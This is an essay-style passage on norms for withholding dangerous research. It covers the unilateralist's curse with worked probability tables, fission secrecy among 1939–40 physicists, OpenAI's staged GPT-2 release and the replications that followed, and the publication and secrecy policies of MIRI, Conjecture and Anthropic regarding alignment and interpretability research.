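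Google had argued that secrecy was justified because the weakness was so hard to fix, but a slow repair also means the secret has to last longer, and several groups were already working on the same problem with published tools. A proof of this kind is better suited to a flaw that a company can repair in a few weeks. It could show the public that the flaw is real while the company prepares a patch, and the researchers could then publish everything. Trail of Bits says the usual practice is to wait about 30 days after a patch is available, and that a proof cannot replace the eventual disclosure. Babbush and Neven's statement gives no date for releasing the circuits.

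The best argument for the delay is that it slowed later improvements to the attack. The contestants made much of their progress with the record-and-replay method, which they might have adopted sooner if Google had published its circuits in March. If so, the best available attack might be two months less advanced when the first capable quantum computer arrives. However, the announcement also brought new people to the problem, and they may have sped up the work more than the secrecy slowed it, though this can't be tested.

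The warning had value, as Symbolic Software's advice to its clients suggests, but Google could have given the same warning by publishing the circuits. That would also have avoided two weeks in which nobody could rely on its proof. Gidney had found his improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper, and he says he often takes months to write things up. Because of that habit and the argument over whether to publish, the method had already stayed private for about ten months when Google announced the result.

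## How a norm of withholding forms, and how one dissenter can break it

When Google withheld the circuits for its quantum attack, Babbush and Neven urged other teams to disclose such attacks the same way. Two months later, Schrottenloher published his circuits in full. He broke no rule, because Google had only proposed the norm and other researchers had not adopted it.

### What makes a practice a norm

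The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow on two conditions. The first is that they expect most of the others to follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that they believe most of the others think they ought to follow it, and may disapprove if they do not, which she calls a normative expectation. Because the preference is conditional, someone who approves of a norm may still break it once she thinks that everyone else has.

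Suppose the team behind Parrot, the invented voice-copying program, withholds its trained model. If a conference would otherwise reject the paper, the team is obeying a rule. If the team has never shared a model and doesn't think about it, it has a habit. If it would withhold the model whatever other speech laboratories did, it has a private policy, as some AI alignment organisations do. The team is following a norm only if it withholds the model partly because it expects other laboratories to do the same and to think badly of a team that did not.

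A norm of withholding is harder to maintain than most because people can't easily see others complying. Researchers see which teams publish but seldom hear about those that withhold results, so they may underestimate how many colleagues hold back. In AI, such a norm would also have to displace an existing one, under which researchers who withhold results risk disapproval. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that early leaders of machine learning deliberately established the expectation that researchers share their advances.

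### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding can fail even if every team cares only about the common good, because a single team that disagrees with the others can publish. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite.

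*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to introduce a simple model. Let V be the true value of publishing a result, counting its effects on everyone. V is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of n teams has the result and estimates V with a random error d. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A team publishes if its estimate, V + d, is above zero.

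Suppose that publishing is harmful by one unit, so V = -1. A team then publishes only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of

p = 1 - F(1) = 1 - 0.841 ≈ 0.16

where F(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The result stays secret only if all n teams hold back, which has a probability of (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one team publishes is therefore

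P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

| Teams that have the result | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

No team in the model is selfish or biased, and a typical team correctly judges that it should not publish. But the team with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of ten estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of two. Economists see the same effect in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

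The curse is worst for results that are only mildly harmful. For a more harmful result, with V = -2, at least one of five teams publishes only about 11% of the time, but this rises to 90% with 100 teams. The model assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Teams that have read the same papers about a danger will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may behave more like three or four independent teams.

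### Ways to lift it

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should make herself less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is for the teams to pool what they know, either by talking until they agree or by voting. This can be awkward for a dangerous result, because the teams may disagree about whether to share the details at all, and they may not know about each other.

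Teams can also defer to a body that decides for all of them. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse, and to consult outside experts about those papers. In 1974, American microbiologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the next year. National laws work less well, since the country with the most favourable view of a result can still allow its publication.

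A convention can help teams that can't communicate. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide. More seriously, each team could imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and act on the outcome it expects. Their slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a team can keep its own opinion of the research result while changing what it does.

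The method of deciding makes a large difference. With five teams and the same assumptions as before, the chances of publication are as follows:

| How the teams decide | Result harmful by one unit | Result beneficial by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One arbitrary team decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
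| Any team can veto publication | Almost 0% | 42% |

A veto produces the same bias in the opposite direction, because the most pessimistic team decides. A review committee that publishes only when every member agrees would block more than half of the mildly beneficial results it reviewed.

A team can also correct for the curse by itself, by asking how good the result is likely to be assuming every other team has looked at it and held back. In one version of the model, results are as likely to be good as bad, and their value varies as much as the teams' errors do. If there are two teams, each should then publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 units; if there are four, the threshold is 1. At that threshold, four teams would release the result that is harmful by one unit about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still release a result that is beneficial by one unit 94% of the time.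 *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse depends on people failing to make this correction. Real researchers seldom know how many other teams have a result, so they would have to guess how much to correct.

### When deference suppresses good work

The main objection to the principle is that much progress came from people who defied their peers. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the American war in Vietnam was going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so was wrong, so if he had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disputes that acting alone usually does harm and adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.

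Bostrom and colleagues raise the Ellsberg case themselves and offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The vote could also include people who would be affected but could not act, and many members of the public would have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead. Scholars in past centuries may also have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse did some good by offsetting their deference. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so that excuse for acting alone is probably weaker.

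The last reply implies that how far a group should defer depends on which way it already leans. University researchers who need papers for their careers lean towards publishing, so some deference should improve their decisions. In a company whose lawyers worry about every release, deference could worsen an existing bias towards silence.

Choosing who gets a vote is also difficult. Researchers who thought a line of work too dangerous may have given it up years ago, so those still able to publish disproportionately approve of it. A vote among them would average out their random errors, but it would not correct for the optimism they share.

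### Physicists and the chain reaction

Nuclear physicists tried to agree to withhold their results in 1939, a few weeks after learning that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that each split might release several neutrons, which could split more nuclei. That would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. He had patented the idea five years earlier and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who he guessed was looking for the same neutrons, and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish.

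Joliot's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi found them too, in separate experiments, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with it. Szilard's friends cabled Paris again, and British physicists offered to cooperate. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because an American news service had already told the press about similar work in Washington. In April the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. The Americans then allowed their papers to be published, and within days physicists in Germany were writing to their government about uranium.

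The unilateralist's curse explains only part of Joliot's decision to publish. He doubted that the others would keep quiet and wanted credit for the discovery, so he had reason to publish even without an unusually optimistic view of atomic bombs. In Bicchieri's terms, he had no empirical expectation that his colleagues would comply. Szilard was asking rivals in several countries to trust one another, and a single press report gave Joliot a reason to distrust the others.

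Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Poland, made the same discovery in 1939 and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham wrote the memorandum that persuaded the British government in 1940, so Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat too much credit when they say he set off the British bomb project by himself. But Rotblat's change of mind shows that a person's silence can depend on what he thinks others are doing.

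Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had more success with a committee in 1940. Editors of American journals agreed to send it any paper about fission, and if its members thought a paper could help an enemy, they asked the authors to delay publication. Authors complied voluntarily, as the US government later hoped cryptographers would. The journals recorded the date each paper arrived so authors could prove their priority after the war. Louis Turner of Princeton worked out in May 1940 that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new bomb material, and the *Physical Review* printed his paper in 1946.

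Breit had several advantages over Szilard. War had begun, so physicists no longer had to imagine the danger, and the German occupation of Paris in June 1940 stopped Joliot's team from competing. A few editors controlled nearly all the journals where an American would publish. Breit's committee also removed the fear of losing credit. But it came too late to stop one important paper on the discovery of element 93, which the *Physical Review* published that same month, while Breit was still organising. British physicists protested because the discovery pointed towards plutonium.

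Withholding results may have hindered the German nuclear project. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement, probably with impure graphite, and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error contributed to this choice, since cost also mattered. But a published American figure would have given him a reason to check his own.

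The same silence helped the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov had co-discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Physicists had written nearly 100 papers on the subject in its first year, so Flerov concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were also sending reports from Britain, and it's unclear how much his letter influenced the decision to start a bomb project. But his reasoning was sound. The better Breit's norm worked, the more obvious the gap in the journals became, and that gap was an unintended existence disclosure.

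### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

The first open test of such a norm in AI began on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, and it could extend a few lines of text into a fairly coherent article. Its largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers set during training. OpenAI at first released only a version with 117 million, and in May it described its plan as a staged release.

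Shevlane interviewed the people involved for his thesis and gave most of them pseudonyms. One senior member of OpenAI remembered using GPT-2 on his laptop in an airport to generate false news about Brexit, and being alarmed at how good it was. He and his colleagues were also thinking about later models. He feared that if the field did not start changing its publication norms while the idea seemed "like a big joke", it would not be ready when the change mattered. A Google team had just listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the uses of a related design, so OpenAI expected competitors soon and wanted to speak first.

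Crootof calls OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to persuade a group to adopt a new norm. The table shows how others responded during 2019.

| Month | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Released GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | Released the version with 345 million and offered larger ones to selected partners |
| May | Grover team | Released code and smaller models, and emailed the largest to researchers who asked |
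| June | Connor Leahy | Announced a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, then withheld it |
| August | OpenAI | Released the version with 774 million |
| August | Brown University students | Released a copy with 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | Released CTRL, a similar model with 1.6 billion |
| September | Grover team | Released its largest model to everyone |
| November | OpenAI | Released the full GPT-2 |

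### The charge of hype

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". One posted that GPT-2 had narrowly beaten the previous best score on a standard test, and added, "So it's dangerous now."

Shevlane thinks that two features of the field made this reaction likely. AI advances in small steps, so a laboratory can rarely show that one model is much more dangerous than the last. Calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is newly powerful, which is a claim to scientific credit. University researchers already resented companies for promoting their papers too well, so they took the warning as advertising, whereas researchers in another field would have been sympathetic.

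The critics were partly right about the evidence. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, looks back on the release in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2024). He admits that the team ran no experiment to support its warning that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others online. It did compare machine-written news with real news, and he thinks this helped outsiders follow its reasoning. Colleagues who cannot judge whether a danger is real have little reason to disapprove of someone who ignores it.

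### Why Leahy held back

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Germany who described himself as a "curious hacker". He spent about 200 hours building his copy, on computers that Google lent him for free and that he valued at about $43,000. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. In June 2019 he announced that he would release the model on July 1 unless someone changed his mind.

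By the next day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators, who told him more about disinformation campaigns. He found them friendlier than he had expected but still leaned towards release. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it was important for laboratories to feel free to take their time when a future system really was dangerous. He said OpenAI's delay was a step towards that.

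That persuaded Leahy at once. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and that he had been part of the problem. He did not want to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate. His opinion of GPT-2 had changed only a little, so he complied while still partly disagreeing, as the principle of conformity calls for.

Leahy gave up less than it first appeared, because his model was much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a short post on the model's quality, he compared the two by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 on three standard tests, and his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released. He still thought someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine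 his message. His decision to withhold it is good evidence that an argument about norms can persuade a determined outsider, but weaker evidence that he would have withheld a model as good as OpenAI's.

### Why the Brown students did not

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2, released their copy in August, and it was nearly as good as the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues write that neither student had worked on language models before and that training took about $50,000 worth of computing. They justified the release by arguing that others could also rebuild the model, an argument Shevlane and Dafoe reject, and that defenders needed such models to counter machine-written text.

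The students had built their copy by adapting the code for Grover. The Grover team had partly followed OpenAI's example by keeping its largest model off the internet, although its lead author thought OpenAI's secrecy was harmful. But the team had published all the code needed to train such a model, which gave the students the means to break the norm. The students had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no answer. They never spoke to OpenAI's policy staff, and nobody had a conversation with them like the one that had changed Leahy's mind.

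One part of Google helped people break the norm while another followed it. The company's cloud-computing business wanted researchers to train large models on Google's chips, and it gave free computing to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team. Shevlane reports that after the publicity around Leahy, staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. A few months later, other Google researchers built a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and withheld it, partly over safety concerns.

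### Who went along, and for how long

Several companies followed OpenAI's schedule. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the risk of fake news was overstated but held back its larger model out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues", which is close to a pure case of following a norm. Other companies had more mixed motives. Hugging Face had promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did, because it felt that doing so would be unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed, and because it expected the wait to be short. The chip maker NVIDIA published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but not the model itself, a decision that a member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity.

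Companies could comply more easily than universities because they already employed policy staff and lawyers and reviewed papers before publication. A university has little power to stop a professor from publishing. At a leading AI conference in 2020, the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers had only university authors. Szilard had failed to secure an agreement that required only a handful of laboratories.

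Before they released CTRL, Salesforce's researchers talked to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, but not to OpenAI's policy team. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and the senior member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model of that quality from malicious users for about four to seven months.

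The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. OpenAI reported in November that the machine-written disinformation it feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. In his 2024 essay, Clark writes that all the misuses OpenAI predicted happened, but mostly years later and with much better models. He and his colleagues had imagined adversaries as skilled as themselves, but most people who would misuse the models were waiting for something easy to use. They also failed to predict what he considers probably the most disruptive use, producing poor-quality text for money.

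Clark suspects that there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because people would have had less desire to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account supports him, since it says that the mystery made the project more enticing. So does the Brown students' title, which ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But OpenAI's example also led AI21 and others to hold back models that they would probably have released otherwise.

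He also argues that controlling such a model for long was hopeless. Even by his conservative estimate, the cost of training one fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts it at around $20. The falling cost is a strong argument against permanent secrecy but not against a delay of a few months, because the cost hardly changed in that time. In 2019 it was still high enough that students needed a company to sponsor them.

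### What the field built afterwards

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish inventions such as a system for making realistic video. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the hosts' account by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports that many guests thought it easier to reduce misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. They also doubted that a review could do more than delay a result, since other laboratories would be close behind.

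In a survey, 20 researchers split into three groups. One thought openness was best in almost every case, another favoured review before publication, and the third wanted to share results within trusted circles. They did agree that if the field restricted publication at all, everyone should use the same standards. The hosts call the sample unscientific and do not say how large each group was. Still, the responses suggest that the field wanted a common norm but could not agree on what it should require.

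The Partnership on AI later listed ways uncoordinated caution can go wrong. A laboratory might delay a system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor might use the time to launch its own system without them. A conference might reject a paper because its authors withheld dangerous data. A student might rebuild a system from the parts its authors thought were safe to release, much as the Brown students had used Grover's code.

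Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021, after two years of meetings. The paper makes six recommendations, and by 2026 some had fared much better than others.

| Recommendation | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authors report their contribution, its likely consequences and the computing they used | Partly adopted: NeurIPS asks about consequences and computing, but OpenAI gave no computing figure for GPT-4 in 2023 |
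| Researchers discuss consequences as a matter of course | Hard to measure |
| Research leaders review projects early | Adopted by some organisations, while conferences still ask when the work is complete |
| Leaders praise people who point out harms | Not a standard practice |
| Peer reviewers judge how well authors discuss consequences | Adopted, then loosened: ICML supplies a stock sentence, and USENIX makes its ethics section optional for 2027 |
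| A separate panel reviews risky papers | Adopted at NeurIPS and some security conferences |

The Partnership cannot take much credit for the successes, because NeurIPS had already sent papers to ethics advisers in 2020 and announced its checklist a few weeks before the recommendations appeared. Most of the recommended practices that survived are written conference rules, which an organiser can introduce without waiting for researchers to change their expectations. The two recommendations that depend most on attitudes, open discussion and praise for people who raise concerns, have had the least visible effect.

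The Partnership on AI foresaw some of the difficulties. It wanted reviewers to judge how carefully authors discussed a risk, and other experts to decide whether the work was too risky to publish. Otherwise, authors who feared rejection would hide the worst dangers. It also suggested that authors write more about consequences when their contribution was larger, but recognised that this might lead them to understate their work. Its other ideas included an advisory board like the one that handled the bird flu papers, and risk levels like those for biological laboratories. AI conferences have adopted neither as a common standard, and still decide such cases one at a time.

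Staged release of downloadable models did not become a norm either. In 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, all at once and with only a licence to restrict its use. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to the model instead. Training GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing as GPT-2, so students with borrowed machines could not train a copy, and OpenAI no longer had to persuade them to hold back.

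## Norms among AI alignment researchers

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to flood the internet with false news. Many AI alignment researchers worry about readers who mean no harm. They expect AI to become dangerously powerful before anyone knows how to control it, so they do not want to speed up its development. They therefore consider it misuse when any competent developer uses an idea from a safety paper to build a stronger system.

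It is hard to keep alignment research from readers who would use it to make AI more capable. Such a reader may work for the same company as the people who need the paper, and breaks no rule by using it. Alignment knowledge is also hard to separate from capabilities knowledge, because a researcher who learns how to steer a powerful AI system will probably learn something about how to build one. Almost any good alignment result might therefore be relevant to capabilities, and its author may not find out for years.

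### MIRI's closed research

Buck Shlegeris was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when he talked Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. By then, MIRI had stopped publishing most of its own research. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

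MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", which meant finding clear concepts for questions that people could not yet discuss without talking nonsense. It hoped to develop a theory of how to build a powerful AI system that pursues the goals people intend, but did not know whether such a theory would also speed up AI. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy and never makes the computer faster, so MIRI would publish a theory like that as widely as possible. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but which the people who developed machine learning depended on. Publishing a theory of that kind might do harm decades later. MIRI thought it could take a very long time to learn which kind of theory it had, so it preferred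 long delays before publishing.

MIRI also argued that secrecy helped its staff to think. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not worked out, and MIRI feared that these included most of the deep ones. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only before telling outsiders. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own accounts, and retreats can be productive for other reasons. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) supposes that much of the retreats' energy comes from being new and short.

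Some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had nothing to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas to strangers takes time, and few people could have used them. MIRI compared its notes to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Outsiders therefore couldn't assume an unpublished result was dangerous, since it might just have been unfinished. MIRI also made exceptions, such as agreeing that Evan Hubinger, who joined after working with researchers at OpenAI, would publish by default.

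MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers. Readers raised other drawbacks in the discussion under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years would be learning from its public work. A doctoral student posting as TurnTrout wrote that it would be frustrating if his dissertation duplicated what MIRI already knew. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field but sensible for an institute that cared only about its own progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give an attacker ideas.

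### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

MIRI's policy on what to publish applied only to its own staff. In *Needed* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, asked alignment researchers to agree on guidelines for what to publish and what to do with the rest. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve the problem alone, because it takes knowledge of both AI and how science progresses. Organisations might already have policies, but as far as she knew they did not compare them, and policies that were each reasonable could together leave everyone worse off.

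She thought that while no single group could build a safe and generally capable AI system by itself, the work was a collective effort and most results should be public. Once one group might be able to build such a system alone, she expected it to have more reason for secrecy. She also wanted several levels of precaution for testing new algorithms, depending on how powerful they might be.

One reader proposed a simple rule for deciding what to publish. Imagine a race between safety research and capability research, in which the world needs to reach a certain level of safety before it reaches a certain level of capability. Suppose that everyone else's work produces r units of safety for each unit of capability. A new paper adds a units of safety and c units of capability. It brings the dangerous level of capability closer by c, so the world loses the rc units of safety it would have gained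 on the way there. The net gain in safety is

a - rc

which is positive if a/c is greater than r. An author should therefore publish if her paper favours safety more than the average piece of future research does. If r is 0.1, a paper with one unit of safety and eight of capability passes, with a gain of 0.2.

Kosoy replied that authors should count their own future work in the average. Suppose the author's later papers are much better for safety than most and raise r to 0.15. The same paper now reduces safety by 0.2 units, so she should withhold it. Kosoy added that progress is partly random, so if the world is on course to fail, a paper that pushes it further in the average direction does harm by leaving less time for a lucky change of course. The rule makes the disagreement clearer, but nobody can measure a, c or r, and authors are tempted to overestimate a.

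Another reader argued that researchers in the rest of AI should help write any guidelines, since these would affect their field. Kosoy disagreed because she believed that most of what those researchers did was harmful, and wrote, "It is from them that I want to withhold things." Her policy would be voluntary, but people who promised to follow it would earn some trust and might hear about unpublished results. Such a group could give its members good reason to expect one another to comply, which Szilard never managed with Joliot. But it could not stop the much larger number of AI researchers outside the group from rediscovering the results independently.

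### Conjecture and EleutherAI

After his experience with GPT-2, Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, an online group that builds open language models, and later Conjecture, a company working on alignment. EleutherAI did not release quite everything, despite its reputation for doing so. Its members weighed up each project and would not have released a model larger or better than any other in the world. But they worked largely in public, so they had trouble containing an idea once someone had mentioned it. Conjecture, by contrast, kept its models private unless it had a reason to release one.

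Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out the rules in detail, partly so that other organisations could copy them and partly so that outsiders could shame the company if it broke them. The policy covered only information that would help people build powerful AI sooner, not embarrassing information. Staff assigned each project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How the project becomes more open |
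|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the list and a coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as another alignment organisation | Every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Any new project that might conceivably improve AI capabilities started out secret. Staff were not supposed to reveal how many secret projects existed, but if someone asked directly, they were supposed to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

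Conjecture kept the lists short because the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. With a 99% chance each, it is 74%. If only five people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do so is 77%. The calculation treats leaks as independent, but one careless habit could spread through an office.

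Conjecture's list of dangerous information started with code and techniques for training AI faster. It also included the fact that Conjecture was using, or merely interested in, a technique others had already published. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, since a rival could learn from it which of thousands of papers was worth reading.

The rules were much clearer about who should decide than about how they should decide. Apart from a few examples, they gave no test for whether an idea was dangerous. They were also biased towards silence, because any project member could veto publication. Leahy, the coordinator, also judged whether a leak had been deliberate, unless he was the suspect.

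### Anthropic's promise about papers

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally does not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. A company that sells AI also has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. Anthropic does publish safety research, including work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

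Anthropic has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier, such as Claude 3 Opus. Critics accuse it of abandoning, without admitting it, an earlier understanding that it would stay slightly behind its competitors. The narrower commitment about papers could still stand, since selling a model does not break it. Outsiders can hardly check, because they cannot tell whether a company is withholding its methods for safety or for profit.

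### Should interpretability research be public?

Interpretability caused the sharpest disagreement, because researchers see it both as one of the best hopes for safety and as a possible source of better AI. The argument for publishing has three premises:

1. People need to understand AI models in order to control them.
2. Publishing helps a small field to grow, by teaching beginners, attracting academics and letting others find mistakes.
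3. The research has done little to make AI more capable, since most advances have come from trial and error and from using more computing power.

The first two are fairly uncontroversial, though some critics would rather recruit people through invitation-only workshops. The third is probably true of past research but may not hold in the future. Interpretability may have been harmless only because it did not work very well. If a tool really explained how a model works, developers could use it to find and fix the model's weaknesses, much as programmers use a debugger. If the research becomes useful for safety and capability at the same time, it will stop being harmless just as it becomes useful for safety. A few discoveries will probably have most of the effect, so a series of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

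In 2023, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, supported interpretability research but thought that people who gained an understanding that could "significantly advance the capabilities frontier" should keep it closed. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay that objects to such caution, quotes him alongside Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group. Shovelain and Mckernon advised people to choose a safer topic than interpretability if they could, or else a safer part of interpretability, and if neither was possible, to be careful about whom they told.

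The same year, researchers discussed a compromise in which authors would sort papers by risk. They would publish most work widely, but would first show a few trusted people and organisations anything with a high potential to improve AI. This avoids treating a whole field as dangerous, but it requires authors to predict what other people will build with their findings, which MIRI had thought nearly impossible.

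Supporters and opponents of publication both cite the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. Supporters argue that a new finding makes a large difference to a small field and hardly any to a huge one. Opponents reply that the huge field has more people ready to exploit it. The formula from the discussion of Kosoy's post accounts for both arguments. A world that does mostly capability research has a low r, which favours publication, but it may also get more capability out of each paper, which raises c. Deciding whether to publish a particular finding therefore requires some idea of who could use it, as well as the size of the two fields.

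The most restrictive position is that alignment researchers should publish almost no ideas about AI. On this view, a paper is worth publishing only if it helps safety more than capability, and hardly any paper does. Careful thinkers are more likely to have worked out an idea already, so publishing it mainly helps careless ones. Even repeating a known idea with a warning is a mistake, because it draws attention to the idea.

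Critics of this position reply that ideas that improve AI are hard to find, and that developers ignore most untested ones because they already have too many. An author who has run experiments to show that her method trains models faster will know that she is doing capability research. This argument is a good reason for beginners not to panic, but it is less reassuring about a skilled group whose experiments work. The critics also expect secrecy to make people afraid to think, the opposite of what MIRI reported. Both effects are plausible. MIRI's researchers could talk privately with colleagues. Someone working alone would have nobody to talk to, because the alignment community had no secure way to share ideas between organisations.

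How much a field would lose by closing depends on what success looks like. If success means finding one insight that explains neural networks, a small closed group might find it. If it means reliable software that every developer uses to inspect models, the field would lose much more by closing, because such tools improve through thousands of small corrections by their users.

### What Hyena took from interpretability

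The usual example of interpretability making AI more capable is Hyena, a language model design published in 2023. It was designed to replace attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each word with the others and becomes slow on long texts. The Hyena paper cites several studies of how Transformers work, including Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, which are components that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next.

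The Hyena team used this research mainly as a source of tests. They trained small models on artificial tasks, such as recalling which item had been paired with another earlier in a sequence, and compared designs by their scores. Interpretability helped the team see what a replacement for attention had to do, but the main parts of Hyena, long filters that mix information across a text and gates that control what passes through, came from other work on processing sequences.

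Good tests speed up design, so this did contribute to capabilities. But the contribution was replaceable, since researchers had been using recall tasks for years before anyone described induction heads. The example shows that developers read interpretability papers and find uses for them. It is much weaker evidence that Hyena would have arrived later if Anthropic had kept its research private, and a single case cannot establish how often interpretability research contributes to capabilities.

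### How the community judged its own secrecy

In 2020 Soares reported that the main project MIRI had been keeping private had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and he did not blame secrecy. MIRI had also kept most of its other research private, and said its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Outsiders therefore could not help find out what had gone wrong, and anyone with a similar idea could learn little from the failure.

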